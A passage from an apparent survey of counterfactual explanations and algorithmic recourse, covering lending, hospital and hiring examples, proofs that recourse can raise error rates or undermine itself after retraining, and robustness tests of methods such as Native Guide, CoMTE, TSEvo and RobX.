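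Access to data probably explains much of the difference. Researchers can obtain large collections of heart traces, intensive care records and glucose readings. Account transactions are harder to share because they reveal where people shop, work and travel, and are commercially valuable to banks.

The uses would also benefit different people. A counterfactual based on a repayment history could help advise the borrower about future payments. For a suspected fraud, a counterfactual would show how a series of transactions would have had to differ to avoid an alert. This could help an investigator dismiss a false alarm, but a bank would probably not want to send it to the suspect. A counterfactual for a price forecast would mainly help an investor check what the model relies on.

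*Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to following a loan over time, but it forecasts the borrower's behaviour rather than explaining the lender's decision. It takes a loan from the online lender LendingClub that the borrower repaid in full over 36 months at an interest rate of 14.99%, and uses GPT-3.5, by now a very old language model, to predict what would have happened at 13.08%. The prompt tells GPT-3.5 to answer as a group of four credit risk experts, and one version also includes a prediction from a statistical model.

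The paper warns that a purely predictive model captures only correlations, and that a different rate might change a borrower's behaviour in ways the training data don't show. Lenders also charge riskier borrowers more, so loans with high rates would default more often even if the rate itself had no effect. On a $10,000 loan, the lower rate would have saved this borrower about $9 a month. She repaid in full at the higher rate, so a prediction that she would also have repaid at the lower one is probably right, but it is weak evidence of how well the method works. To measure how the rate affects repayment, a lender would have to offer different rates to similar borrowers at random and compare how many repaid.

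## When following a counterfactual helps or fails: arguments and proofs

Recorded data cannot show what happens to people who act on a counterfactual, but researchers have worked out in theory what must be true for the action to work. A refused borrower who reads "with $10,000 more in income, you would have been approved" and sets out to earn it is relying on several unstated assumptions. Researchers have also studied what can happen when those assumptions fail, and when many people follow the same kind of advice.

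### Hidden assumptions

Barocas and colleagues argue that a counterfactual works as advice only if the change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do, and doing it leaves her other features unchanged. They add that the data must show how hard each change would be, and the model must stay the same until she reapplies.

An invented example, based on one of theirs, shows how easily the first two can fail. A lender computes 0.02 × income (in thousands of dollars) + 0.1 × years in the current job, and approves anyone who scores at least 1.4. An applicant earns $45,000 and has been in her job for three years. The lender tells her that she would have qualified with an income of $55,000.

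| What she does | Income | Years in job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 3 | 1.2 | Refused |
| Matches the counterfactual exactly | 55 | 3 | 1.4 | Approved |
| Moves to a job that pays 55 | 55 | 0 | 1.1 | Refused |
| Stays a year and gets a $5,000 raise | 50 | 4 | 1.4 | Approved |

Changing jobs leaves her further from approval than before, although she would be approved with half the raise if she stayed in her current job. She can't know this because the counterfactual doesn't mention how long she has been in her job.

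The lender also can't tell from its data how much effort a change would take. Barocas and colleagues imagine someone who could qualify with either $5,000 more in income or six more months in the same job. If getting the raise would take six months of gruelling work, they might as well wait, but if they need the money now and have a better-paid job offer, income is the more useful feature to mention. Advice can also conflict with a person's other needs. Someone who needs the health insurance that comes with a new job is unlikely to stay in the old one to qualify for a loan. To give advice that suits each applicant, the lender would have to know about their health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, since an explanation meant to respect an applicant's autonomy would require invading their privacy.

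Lenders retrain their models regularly, so the threshold may have changed by the time she earns the extra money. Wachter and colleagues have proposed treating a counterfactual as a promise that the lender would have to honour even if its current model would reject her.

Following a counterfactual can fail even with a fixed model if increasing a feature doesn't always improve the applicant's chances. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that favours people with two to four years in their job but not those with five or more, so an applicant who overshoots the target could be refused again. They also point out that a counterfactual that leads to a loan at a high interest rate may be useless to someone who would only accept a low one. The lender decides which rate to aim for when it computes the advice.

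### Salary, savings and causal recourse

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, deal with the assumption that features change independently. In their example, a lender approves an applicant if

salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000

The applicant has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. Savings are multiplied by five, so her total is 75,000 + 125,000 = 200,000, which is 25,000 below the threshold of 225,000. A method that treats salary and savings as independent gives two options for reaching it: a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000.

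But people who earn more usually save more. Suppose her savings rise by 30 cents for every extra dollar of salary. A raise of Δ then adds Δ to the total directly and 5 × 0.3 × Δ = 1.5Δ through her savings, or 2.5Δ in all. She needs 2.5Δ = 25,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. Her salary would be $85,000 and her savings $28,000, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The raise in the usual counterfactual was 2.5 times as large.

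The calculation has three steps, which also work for more complicated cases. In this example, savings equal 0.3 × salary plus a personal amount from factors outside the model. The program first calculates her personal amount from her current record as $25,000 − $22,500 = $2,500. It then sets her salary to the new value. Finally, it recomputes everything that depends on salary while keeping her personal amount fixed, so her savings become $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000.

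In symbols, Karimi and colleagues' search for the cheapest action is:

minimise cost(a) subject to f(x(a)) = y′

Here a is an action, such as raising her salary by $10,000, and x(a) is her profile after the action has had all its effects. They prove that, if the causal model is right, the best action never requires more effort than one taken directly from a counterfactual.

In the salary example, the ordinary counterfactual wastes effort but still works, because a raise of $25,000 would take her total to 262,500, well above the threshold. In other cases, side effects can cancel out the benefit. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers whose model predicts a better rice harvest at a higher altitude. Moving the paddy 100 metres uphill also lowers the temperature by about 1°C, so the predicted harvest may not improve. They prove that following a counterfactual is guaranteed to produce the profile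 it describes, whatever the causal relationships, only if the changed features have no effect on any others.

This is rarely true of data recorded over time, where today's value usually affects tomorrow's. Timing also matters in the salary example. If the applicant reapplied on the day of her $10,000 raise, before she had saved any of it, her total would be 210,000 and the lender would refuse her again.

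Causal recourse requires knowing how the features affect one another. If her savings rose by only 10 cents per dollar, the recommended raise would leave her at 85,000 + 5 × 26,000 = 215,000, and she would need a raise of about $16,700 instead. A lender can't simply estimate the 30 cents by comparing customers, because high earners may save more for other reasons, such as being older. In their paper on improvement-focused recourse, König and colleagues acknowledge that full causal models are rarely available. They describe a version that needs only a diagram of which features affect which, and gives the average effect among similar people. This version is less precise for the individual. For instance, the applicant's own savings habits would no longer count if savings were among the features affected by the action.

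### A changed decision or a changed outcome

Causal recourse predicts how an action will change the applicant's profile, but its goal is still to change the model's decision. It can therefore recommend cough drops to the hospital visitor who wants to pass a Covid screening. König and colleagues' alternative replaces the condition that the model's decision changes (acceptance) with a condition that the real outcome probably changes (improvement):

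minimise cost(a) subject to P(good outcome after a) ≥ γ

For the visitor, a good outcome is not being infected, and γ is the required probability of that outcome, such as 0.95. The method uses only features that cause the outcome, such as vaccination, and not symptoms of it. It therefore can't recommend cough drops, which don't affect infection.

An action that improves the outcome also needs to be recognised by the model, or the person gains nothing from the decision. König and colleagues prove a lower limit on the chance of acceptance. Suppose the model gives each person a score between 0 and 1, accepts those above a threshold t, and on average scores people who took the action at γ, their true chance of a good outcome. People it accepts score at most 1, and people it refuses score at most t. If it accepts a share η of them, the average score γ can't exceed η + (1 − η)t. Rearranging gives

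η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% get accepted. With γ = 0.6, the guarantee falls to 20%. An ideal ordinary model meets the requirement about average scores for the less demanding version of the method. The individual version needs a special model that also uses the person's original record and what she has done since.

König and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people, for whom they could compute the real outcome of any action. In one simulation, an employer predicts programming skill from features such as a university degree and activity on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. Ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as adding more commits (saved changes to code). These changes led the model to predict that people were skilled, but almost nobody became a better programmer. Improvement-focused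 recourse recommended getting a degree or more experience, which did improve people's skills but took far more effort. The simulations assumed that the causal model was correct, so they don't show how well the method would work if it relied on a typical lender's guesses about causes.

König and colleagues argue that advice that leads to real improvement is better for both lender and applicant. If a lender promises to honour advice that doesn't improve anything, it commits itself to decisions it knows to be wrong. If it makes no promise, the applicant may follow the advice and still be refused under a later model. Any accurate model's predictions should reflect a real improvement.

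This argument is convincing for an applicant who would have defaulted, but less so for one who would have repaid the loan and was refused by mistake. An easy change that gets her accepted corrects the lender's error, while advice to improve puts the work of correcting it on her. The lender can't use the applicants' records to tell the two cases apart, which is why it made the mistake. König and colleagues themselves allow that gaming a model may be justified if the model's purpose is morally questionable.

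### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The best-known case of a model whose predictions would be dangerous as advice is a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as lower-risk because they had received intensive care. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) traces the pattern to a large American project in the mid-1990s, which tried to predict which patients were likely to die so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home.

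Caruana and colleagues found the same pattern with asthma when they trained a newer kind of model on one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients with 46 features each. The model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more intensive care. The same problem can affect recommendations that are less absurd than developing asthma.

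Other patterns came from how staff recorded the data. The model rated patients as lower-risk if nobody had measured their blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, probably because doctors don't order it for people who look healthy. A counterfactual could therefore lower a patient's predicted risk by removing the test. Heart rate was recorded as 0 for 91% of patients, meaning that it was normal or nobody had measured it. For a patient with a rate of 150, the program could propose a change to 0, which is common in the data but, taken literally, means that the heart has stopped.

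Caruana and colleagues recommend models that people can read and edit, so that experts can remove or reverse the asthma effect. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, think that this leaves the underlying problem in place. The model correctly estimated a patient's chance of survival with the usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know his chance if they sent him home. The original researchers had openly assumed that the two would be similar for low-risk patients, but for asthmatics they were very different. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) describes the quantity users needed slightly differently, as the risk of death if all patients received the same quality of care. Lasko and colleagues' version is closer to the choice a doctor faces when deciding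 whom to send home.

The case also shows a limit of the rule that advice should change only causes of the outcome. Under the hospitals' policy, a record of asthma did help patients survive, because it got them into intensive care. A causal diagram that left out treatment would show an arrow from asthma to survival, so asthma would qualify as something to change under improvement-focused recourse. The diagram has to include treatment to avoid this mistake.

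Schulam and Saria state the assumptions needed to predict a patient's future under a different course of treatment. The recorded outcome after a treatment must be the one the treatment would produce if a doctor chose it deliberately. The records must contain everything that influenced both the patient's later health and the staff's choices of what to do and when. The timing of measurements must not reveal anything more about the measured values. The data alone cannot confirm any of these assumptions, and the last is particularly doubtful in intensive care because staff check sicker patients more often. A program that searches for a valid counterfactual checks none of them, so its output can't be evidence about treatment.

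### How recourse can raise the error rate

Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) prove in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* that a lender's decisions often get worse when people follow the advice, even if following it makes them more likely to repay.

This happens because a counterfactual gives the smallest change that would alter the decision. That change takes people just to the threshold, where the model's predictions are least certain. If a lender approves anyone who is at least 50% likely to repay, people who have just reached the threshold are about 50% likely to repay. When the lender refused them, it was fairly sure that many of them would not repay, but now it can't confidently predict whether they will.

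Fokkema and colleagues consider two extremes. In the compliant case, people who change their features become as likely to repay as those who already had such features. In the defiant case, their features change but their chance of repaying stays the same. The table shows what happens to 100 refused applicants, 20 of whom would have repaid, if they all take the advice. An error is refusing someone who would have repaid or approving someone who defaults. The last column assumes the lender gains one unit from each loan repaid and loses one on each default.

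| Situation | Loans repaid | Defaults | Errors | Lender's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recourse, all 100 refused | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Recourse, compliant | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Recourse, defiant | 20 | 80 | 80 | −60 |

In general, if N refused people take the advice and G of them would have repaid without it, the number of errors changes by N/2 − G in the compliant case and by N − 2G in the defiant case. Errors increase in both cases whenever fewer than half of these people would have repaid without the advice. An ideal model refuses only people who are less than 50% likely to repay, so recourse always adds errors for such a model. In one simulated population, split evenly between the two classes, the error rate rose from about 0.1 to 0.31 when everyone complied and to 0.5 when everyone was defiant.

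The theorem assumes that the model is the best possible one, or close to it, and that the two kinds of error count equally. It also assumes that people stop at the threshold, which they will if going further always takes more effort, and that good and bad outcomes are equally likely there. For a less than ideal model, Fokkema and colleagues show that the result still holds in the defiant case if at least half of the refused people who take the advice would have had a bad outcome. In the compliant case, the share must be slightly more than half, by a margin that depends on how far the chances at the threshold differ from 50%.

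Real lenders often don't meet the condition about equal errors, and the error rate is then a poor guide to harm. If a default costs nine times as much as a repaid loan earns, the lender should refuse anyone who is less than 90% likely to repay, so most of the people it refuses might have repaid. Suppose 70 out of 100 refused applicants would have repaid, and all 100 get approved by gaming the model. The number of errors falls from 70 to 30, but the lender loses 200 units, because the 70 repaid loans earn one unit each and the 30 defaults cost nine units each.

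The error rate can also make recourse look worse than it is. In the compliant row of the table, 50 people get loans and repay them, and the lender is no worse off than before. Another 50 default, which may damage them for years. The error rate doesn't measure how much a loan helps or how much a default hurts, and whether the result is good overall depends on both.

A more demanding target would avoid the problem. If the advice took all 100 people to a real 95% chance of repaying, only five of the lender's decisions would be wrong, compared with 20 without recourse. Improvement-focused recourse aims for this by setting γ well above the threshold, but this works only if its causal model is right. Fokkema and colleagues note that methods that make counterfactuals more plausible reduce errors only by luck, because they check whether a profile looks common, not whether people with that profile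 repay.

A lender that expects people to follow its advice can also raise the threshold. Suppose it would normally approve a score of 1.0 and knows that refused applicants will make up a gap of as much as 0.4. It can then raise the threshold to 1.4. Applicants who started between 1.0 and 1.4 now have to do extra work for a loan they would have got anyway, and those below 1.0 are still refused. If the work doesn't affect repayment, recourse only burdens the applicants who do it. If the work makes them more likely to repay, they still carry that burden, but fewer of them default and the lender's error rate falls. Fokkema and colleagues prove both results for models that can accommodate such a shift, and the second is the only favourable result in their analysis.

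They also ran simulations with three public datasets, two on credit and one on income. The datasets don't show how people would have fared after a change, so they used a separately trained model to generate the outcomes and assumed that everyone complied. Errors rose in most tests on the income data and on one of the credit datasets. With one neural network, the error rate on the income data rose from 0.16 to between 0.25 and 0.28, depending on the counterfactual method. Exceptions included a tree-based model whose error rate fell from 0.15 to 0.05. On the second credit dataset, where only 7% of people had a bad outcome, errors seemed to fall, but the estimates varied too much to be sure.

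Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is unsuitable for wide use unless it is nearly always beneficial. Few kinds of financial advice would meet that strict standard. Their proofs do establish that a lender can't assume recourse is harmless just because its model is accurate, since that accuracy is part of the reason errors increase.

### When many people follow the same advice

The arguments so far assume a fixed model, but in practice the lender or employer will eventually retrain it on data that include people who followed its advice. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) study whether the advice still leads to acceptance after such retraining. They call a method performatively valid if the best possible updated model would still accept everyone whom the original model would accept, however many people had followed the advice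 in the meantime.

Their main example is again an employer who looks at degrees and GitHub activity. Suppose 100 applicants are very active on GitHub and 80 of them are qualified, so the employer invites all 100 to interviews. It tells refused applicants to be more active. Another 100 people, none qualified, install a tool that makes automatic commits every day. Now only 80 of the 200 active applicants (40%) are qualified, so a retrained model with a 50% threshold refuses all 200. The people who followed the advice have wasted their time, and the 80 qualified programmers who were active from the start also lose their interviews.

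Advice to get a master's degree is more reliable than advice to increase GitHub activity, because studying teaches people something. A degree is a cause of being qualified, while GitHub activity is an effect of it. König and colleagues prove that, if no unrecorded factor influences more than one of the variables, advice can undermine itself only by telling people to change an effect or by relying on an effect to decide whom to advise and what to recommend.

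In a medical example, a closed psychiatric hospital decides whether a patient may spend a day outside. It adds a general risk score to the result of a quick mood examination that day, and lets the patient out if the sum is at least 0. Higher numbers mean lower risk. A patient with a general score of −1 and a mood result of 0 is refused. The smallest change to the mood result that would get him out is a rise to 1, which he can achieve by giving different answers. If many patients do this, the examination will predict the risk of self-harm less well, and an updated model will rely more on the general score. The hospital will then refuse him again despite his better answers.

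Advice to change a cause can undermine itself, though it is harder to see how. In another example from König and colleagues, all applicants with a degree are active on GitHub, and 55% of them are qualified. Among those without a degree, only the qualified ones are active. The employer therefore refuses people who have neither a degree nor any activity, and tells them to get a degree. But their inactivity was a sign that they lacked a less visible quality, which König and colleagues call autonomy. A degree makes only 2 in 11 of them qualified. If 22 of them join 100 existing graduates, 55 + 4 = 59 of the 122 are qualified, which is 48%, so the updated model refuses everyone with a degree. The degree did make a few people qualified, but the advice brought in graduates who were less likely to be qualified than the existing ones, and the model can't distinguish the two groups.

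The general condition is that, once the employer knows someone's new features, learning that she followed advice must reveal nothing more about whether she is qualified. König and colleagues identify two common situations in which advice about causes meets this condition. In one, the hidden influences change between applications, as the weather or a patient's mood might. In the other, they stay the same but combine with the recorded features in a simple way, such as by addition, so that the old and new records give the same information about them. Improvement-focused recourse is guaranteed to be performatively valid in both situations, but ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse are not, because they may recommend changing effects.

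Simulations supported this. In a setting based on college admissions data, where the model predicted first-year grades, acceptance among people who had followed ordinary counterfactuals or causal recourse fell by nearly 80% after the model was updated. Acceptance among people who had followed improvement-focused recourse didn't fall in any of the settings. König and colleagues had made effects easier to change than causes so that the methods would produce different recommendations. They also assumed that a third of the new training data came from people who had acted on those recommendations. A lender with few reapplicants would see a much smaller shift, and a lender whose model used only causes of repayment might see no difference between the methods.

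### Explanations that are not meant as advice

Nearly all of these objections assume that somebody acts on the counterfactual, but an explanation can have other purposes. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that helping people understand a decision should take priority over telling them how to reverse it. They imagine a bank that refuses a 65-year-old a loan mainly because of his age. He would have got the loan if he had been five to ten years younger, or if he had had $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. He could act on the advice about debt and income, but it hides the main reason and makes the refusal look like his own responsibility. If he is told about his age, all he can do is ask whether the bank was entitled to consider it, which may be what he most needs to know.

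A counterfactual that only describes the model doesn't depend on how the world works. Wachter and colleagues compare it to a statement about what someone believes, which can be accurate even if the belief is false. In the salary example, the lender would have approved the applicant with a salary of $100,000 and savings of $25,000. That is true even if nobody could get such a raise without also saving more. Side effects, real outcomes and other applicants' behaviour don't affect whether the claim is true. Neither does retraining, since a new model can't change why the old one refused her. Where recourse would do harm, Fokkema and colleagues suggest explanations for contesting decisions as an alternative.

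The reply doesn't help anyone choose among many true counterfactuals. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare this choice to researchers trying one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant. One refusal can have thousands of counterfactuals, so a bank could give the applicant one and a regulator another. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want explanations to identify the core reasons for a decision but don't offer a method for finding them. The nearest counterfactual may not contain the main reason, as the applicant with high credit use found. A counterfactual that is accurate about the model can also mislead a doctor who reads "lower risk with chronic lung disease" as a fact about patients.

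People may also act on an explanation that nobody intended as advice. An applicant who learns that $55,000 would have been enough may try to reach that figure. The lender could tell her which other features have to stay the same and how long it will honour the figure. But then it is giving advice, and has to consider whether following it would make her more likely to repay.

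## Computer tests of reliability

Proofs can show how a counterfactual might stop working, but researchers need computer tests to measure how often it does. These tests need no participants. Researchers generate counterfactuals for one model and one set of records, slightly change the data, the model or the population, and then count how many counterfactuals still get the desired output. Most of this work uses tabular data, such as loan applications. Schlegel and Seidl still list robustness as a topic for future research on time series, though a few groups have begun to test it.

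### Noise in heart traces

In December 2025, Chukwu and colleagues tested Native Guide (which they call NG-CF), CoMTE, TSEvo and AB-CF, which replaces a few influential segments of a recording. They used four public datasets, three of heart traces and one on epilepsy. For each method and dataset, they picked 100 test cases at random and sought a counterfactual for each in the class the model ranked second most likely.

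Some searches failed before the researchers added any noise. ECG200 is a set of heart traces with one channel, 96 time points and two classes. On this dataset, AB-CF gave no valid counterfactual for 40 of the 100 cases, Native Guide for 28, and CoMTE and TSEvo for 10 each. On TwoLeadECG, another set of heart traces, no method failed.

The researchers then added random (Gaussian) noise to every time point of the originals and the valid counterfactuals, and checked whether the model still put each one in the same class. At a noise level of 0.4, the standard deviation of the noise is 40% of the recording's. At that level on ECG200, fewer than 40% of the counterfactuals from TSEvo and Native Guide kept their class. More than 65% of the originals kept theirs even at a level of 1.2, where the noise varies more than the heartbeat does. The share of AB-CF's counterfactuals that kept their class also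 fell quickly as noise increased, while CoMTE's share fell gradually. These percentages leave out the searches that had already failed. If those searches are included, fewer than 29 of the 100 cases had a Native Guide counterfactual that kept its class at a noise level of 0.4, and fewer than 36 had one from TSEvo.

The table gives averages for the valid counterfactuals on ECG200 before the researchers added noise. Confidence is the model's probability for the class it predicts.

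| Method | Missing or invalid, out of 100 | Confidence compared with original | Total absolute change | Time points left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB-CF | 40 | −0.19 | 30 | 45% |
| Native Guide | 28 | −0.26 | 19 | 56% |
| TSEvo | 10 | −0.43 | 17 | 73% |
| CoMTE | 10 | +0.01 | 42 | 0% |

Confidence can't exceed 1, so TSEvo's counterfactuals had an average confidence of at most about 0.58. With two classes, the classification changes at 0.5, so many of them must have been only just across the decision boundary.

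The refused loan applicant's case shows how a small change can reverse a decision near the boundary. With an income of 55 and credit use at 40% of her limit, she scores exactly 1 and qualifies. If her credit use is 41% when she reapplies, she scores 0.97 and the lender refuses her again. If small errors in her data shift her score at random, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, her chance of approval is 50% at a true score of 1, 84% at 1.1 and 98% at 1.2. Most original records are well away from the boundary, so noise affects them less.

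By the same reasoning, about half of the counterfactuals at the boundary should survive noise that is equally likely to push them either way. A rate below 40% suggests that the noise pushed them back towards the original class more often than not. The effect also depended on which class a counterfactual was aimed at. With noise of 0.2, the model's confidence in counterfactuals generally fell, but it rose for some of those that TSEvo and Native Guide had aimed at one of the two classes. Chukwu and colleagues warn that some users would therefore get less reliable counterfactuals than others.

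CoMTE probably held up better because its counterfactuals were real recordings. CoMTE swaps whole channels, and ECG200 has only one, so it replaced the entire trace with someone else's. The model's confidence was roughly as high for these traces as for the originals. But CoMTE changed every time point, and its total change was about two and a half times TSEvo's.

The experiment was small. ECG200 has 100 training traces and TwoLeadECG only 23. The researchers mostly used default settings, and they limited TSEvo to 200 rounds to save computing time. They also added noise to each time point independently, whereas a loose electrode or a moving patient would distort a whole stretch. A noise level of 0.4 is also quite severe. It would move a 96-point trace with a standard deviation of 1 by a straight-line distance of about 3.9, while TSEvo's own changes averaged 2.9 in one direction and 4.5 in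 the other. The experiment is therefore less reliable as an estimate of how often counterfactuals would fail in a hospital than as evidence that they are more fragile than ordinary recordings.

A test published in August 2026 gave similar results. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) added noise to randomly chosen time points in counterfactuals for two artificial datasets. CoMTE's counterfactuals again held up well, while the proportion of valid ones from CONFETTI fell sharply. In separate tests on one of these datasets, the model's average confidence was 0.51 for CONFETTI's counterfactuals and more than 0.92 for CoMTE's. CONFETTI changed about 36% of the values, while CoMTE changed all of them.

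Zheng and colleagues propose TimeX++, which is designed to be robust while changing less of the recording. It trains one network to mark the parts of a recording that the classification depends on, and another to generate a counterfactual, with a penalty for changes outside those parts. When they added noise to half of the time points, more than 80% of its counterfactuals remained valid. In separate tests, it changed less than 30% of the values. The results are promising, but they come from the method's designers, and the noise test used only artificial data.

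### Retraining on new data

In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) made an early attempt to measure how much advice stops working when a lender retrains its model. They trained a model, generated advice for the people it classed unfavourably, and trained a second model of the same type on a newer or corrected dataset. They then counted how many of the recommended profiles the second model rejected.

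The results varied widely. One pair of models predicted bail outcomes, using data from 1978 and 1980. With logistic regression, a simple formula much like the invented lender's, both versions were at least 94% accurate, but the new version rejected 98% of the counterfactuals generated by Wachter and colleagues' method. With a large neural network, it rejected 0.1%. On the German credit data, where the second dataset corrected errors in the first, the new model rejected 4% of that method's counterfactuals with logistic regression and 37% with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. With a random forest, it also rejected 96% of the recommendations from causal recourse. These figures show that an accurate new model can invalidate nearly all the advice generated from the old one, but they don't establish a typical rate.

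Rawal and colleagues also argue that cheaper recourse is more likely to fail, because it tends to stop closer to the boundary. For a linear model whose boundary shifts by a distance δ, they derive the share that fails, assuming that the distances by which counterfactuals overshoot the old boundary follow an exponential distribution. If the average overshoot is d, the share is

1 − e^(−δ/d)

About 10% of the counterfactuals fail if the boundary moves by a tenth of the average overshoot, and 63% fail if it moves by the full average overshoot.

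The newest test, Kostrzewa and Zięba's *Robust to Which Model Change?* (September 2026), shows that the type of model change matters as well as its size. They compared eight counterfactual methods on four tables of data, training five neural networks on each. They made 200 altered versions of each network in eight ways, including adding or deleting data, mislabelling some cases, changing the network's size and starting the training from different random values. They generated the counterfactuals once and tested them on every altered version.

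The altered networks classed only about 3% of ordinary test cases differently, averaged across the four tables and eight kinds of change. But on the HELOC table, FICO's data on people who applied for credit secured on their homes, they rejected 48% of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method. Both figures can hold because ordinary cases can be far from the boundary, while this method looks for points close to it, where a small shift matters most.

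Some methods offer mathematical guarantees of robustness, but these cover only the type of change the methods were designed for. APΔS protects against small random changes to a network's parameters. On a table of breast cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals survived that type of change, but only 11% survived when Kostrzewa and Zięba retrained the network from different random starting values. A lender that retrains from scratch therefore can't rely on such a guarantee.

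### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even a lender that never retrains its model may have chosen it over others that were just as accurate. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) tests whether counterfactuals generated for one model also hold for others of similar accuracy. It uses two credit datasets, HELOC and Give Me Some Credit, and compares two methods that look for small changes with one that searches an autoencoder's compressed representation of the data.

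Other models accepted the autoencoder's counterfactuals more often than those from other methods in almost every comparison. On Give Me Some Credit, people whom the model correctly approved generally paid on time, and the autoencoder's counterfactuals reflected this. One of the other methods often left late payments unchanged and altered something else, which kept the change small but made less sense as advice. The autoencoder's recommendations required larger changes. Other models did not always accept realistic counterfactuals, however. On HELOC, random forests accepted fewer than one in six of the counterfactuals generated for a linear model, whichever method produced them.

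Pawelczyk and colleagues treat this disagreement as a problem for advice, but Freiesleben and colleagues argue that it can also give an applicant grounds to contest a decision.

### Hiding cheaper recourse for one group

An auditor can use counterfactuals to check for discrimination by comparing how much men and women would have to change to get a loan. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that a lender could cheat on this test. The paper describes neural networks trained so that counterfactual searches found changes of similar size for both groups. After a tiny alteration to the favoured group's records, however, the same searches found much smaller changes for that group. In one example, the alteration was half a year in a man's age.

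On the German credit data, the tiny change roughly halved how much men had to alter to get a better decision, and the manipulated networks were about as accurate as one trained normally. On data about crime in American communities, the same kind of change reduced the alterations needed for the favoured group by a factor of up to 20. The manipulation works because gradient search stops at the first good solution it reaches, and a slightly different starting point can lead to a very different solution.

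Slack and colleagues also tested defences. In one experiment on the crime data, starting the search from a randomly altered version of each record reduced the hidden advantage to a factor of 1.2, though the model's accuracy fell from about 81% to 75%. Using fewer features in the search or a smaller network also helped. The attack relies on the lender knowing which method the auditor will use, so keeping the method secret could also make cheating harder. The researchers tested only neural networks and gradient-based searches, and they did not report any case of a lender manipulating a real credit model.

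### Simulated groups

Advice can also change a model by changing the data it learns from. In *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*, Altmeyer, Giovan and colleagues (2023) simulated this over 50 rounds. In each round, a number of people equal to 5% of the unfavourable class followed their counterfactuals exactly, and the program then trained the model further on the changed data. They tried several counterfactual methods on artificial data and three real datasets, two about credit and one about house prices.

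The models became less accurate on test data from the original population. The average F-score fell most on data about credit card defaults, by more than 10 percentage points. In the worst cases on one artificial dataset, the initial and final models gave different results for nearly 25% of people.

The simulation treated everyone who followed the advice as creditworthy from then on, so the model learned that people just past the threshold were good borrowers. The threshold then moved towards applicants the model used to reject. Later applicants would need to change less, but more of the people the lender approved might default. In the simulations by König and colleagues, the model instead learned from people's real outcomes and rejected many of those who had followed the advice. Recourse may therefore make a lender more lenient or stricter depending on whether the lender knows who has repaid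 before it retrains the model.

Altmeyer and colleagues found that stricter counterfactuals reduced these shifts on artificial data. In one version, each counterfactual had to reach a predicted probability of 90% instead of 50%. The benefit was less clear on the real datasets. No new applicants arrived in the simulation to dilute the effect.

### A safety margin and its cost

Advising a larger change than the minimum needed for approval can also protect the applicant if the model later changes. Suppose the invented lender calculates its advice for a score of 1.2 instead of 1. The refused applicant, who earns $45,000, would then have to earn $60,000 instead of $55,000. If the lender retrains its model and the weight on income falls from 0.04 to 0.038, she would score 0.89 with $55,000 and be refused, but 1.08 with $60,000 and be approved.

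The margin increases the raise she needs by half. If her income rises by $2,500 a year, she has to wait six years instead of four, and the lender has two more years to change its model again. If the model stays the same, the extra $5,000 is unnecessary.

RobX builds in a margin without predicting how the model will change. It makes many slightly altered copies of a candidate counterfactual, averages the model's probability for the desired class across the copies, and subtracts the standard deviation. If the result is too low, RobX moves the candidate towards a real favourable case that passes the test. The table shows how RobX and some of the other methods performed on HELOC in Kostrzewa and Zięba's comparison. The last column gives the average change per feature, in units of that feature's median absolute deviation.

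| Method | Valid after model changes | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 52% | 0.435 |
| Nearest real favourable case | 83% | 0.858 |
| RobX, moderate margin | 100% | 0.959 |
| RobX, strict margin | 100% | 1.367 |
| APΔS | 95% | 0.363 |

With the moderate margin, applicants would have to change about 2.2 times as much as with Wachter and colleagues' method. The strict margin requires 43% more change than the moderate one, with no added benefit in this test.

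APΔS tests each candidate counterfactual on more than 1,000 slightly altered copies of the network. Its counterfactuals were both closer to the original inputs and far more robust than those from Wachter and colleagues' method, so robustness doesn't always require a larger change. But on the breast cancer data, only 59% of APΔS's counterfactuals survived on average, and it ran out of time on about 10% of requests. A lender would need to test a method on its own data, with the kind of retraining it does, before deciding how large a margin to require.

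Another method, BetaRCE, retrains the model many times and looks for a counterfactual that most of the resulting models accept. On HELOC, 98% of its counterfactuals remained valid, with an average change of 0.920. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that BetaRCE has to check each candidate against all of these models, while RobX depends on the accuracy of a single model's probabilities. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes an approach that computes a region of valid counterfactuals instead of one point. An applicant could then aim for a range of incomes, which is useful because few people can reach an exact figure.

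Making a model less sensitive to small changes in its input can make it harder for people to get a different decision. Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, studied models trained to resist adversarial perturbations. As the models became more resistant, people had to change more to get a different decision, and the recourse methods found a valid counterfactual less often.

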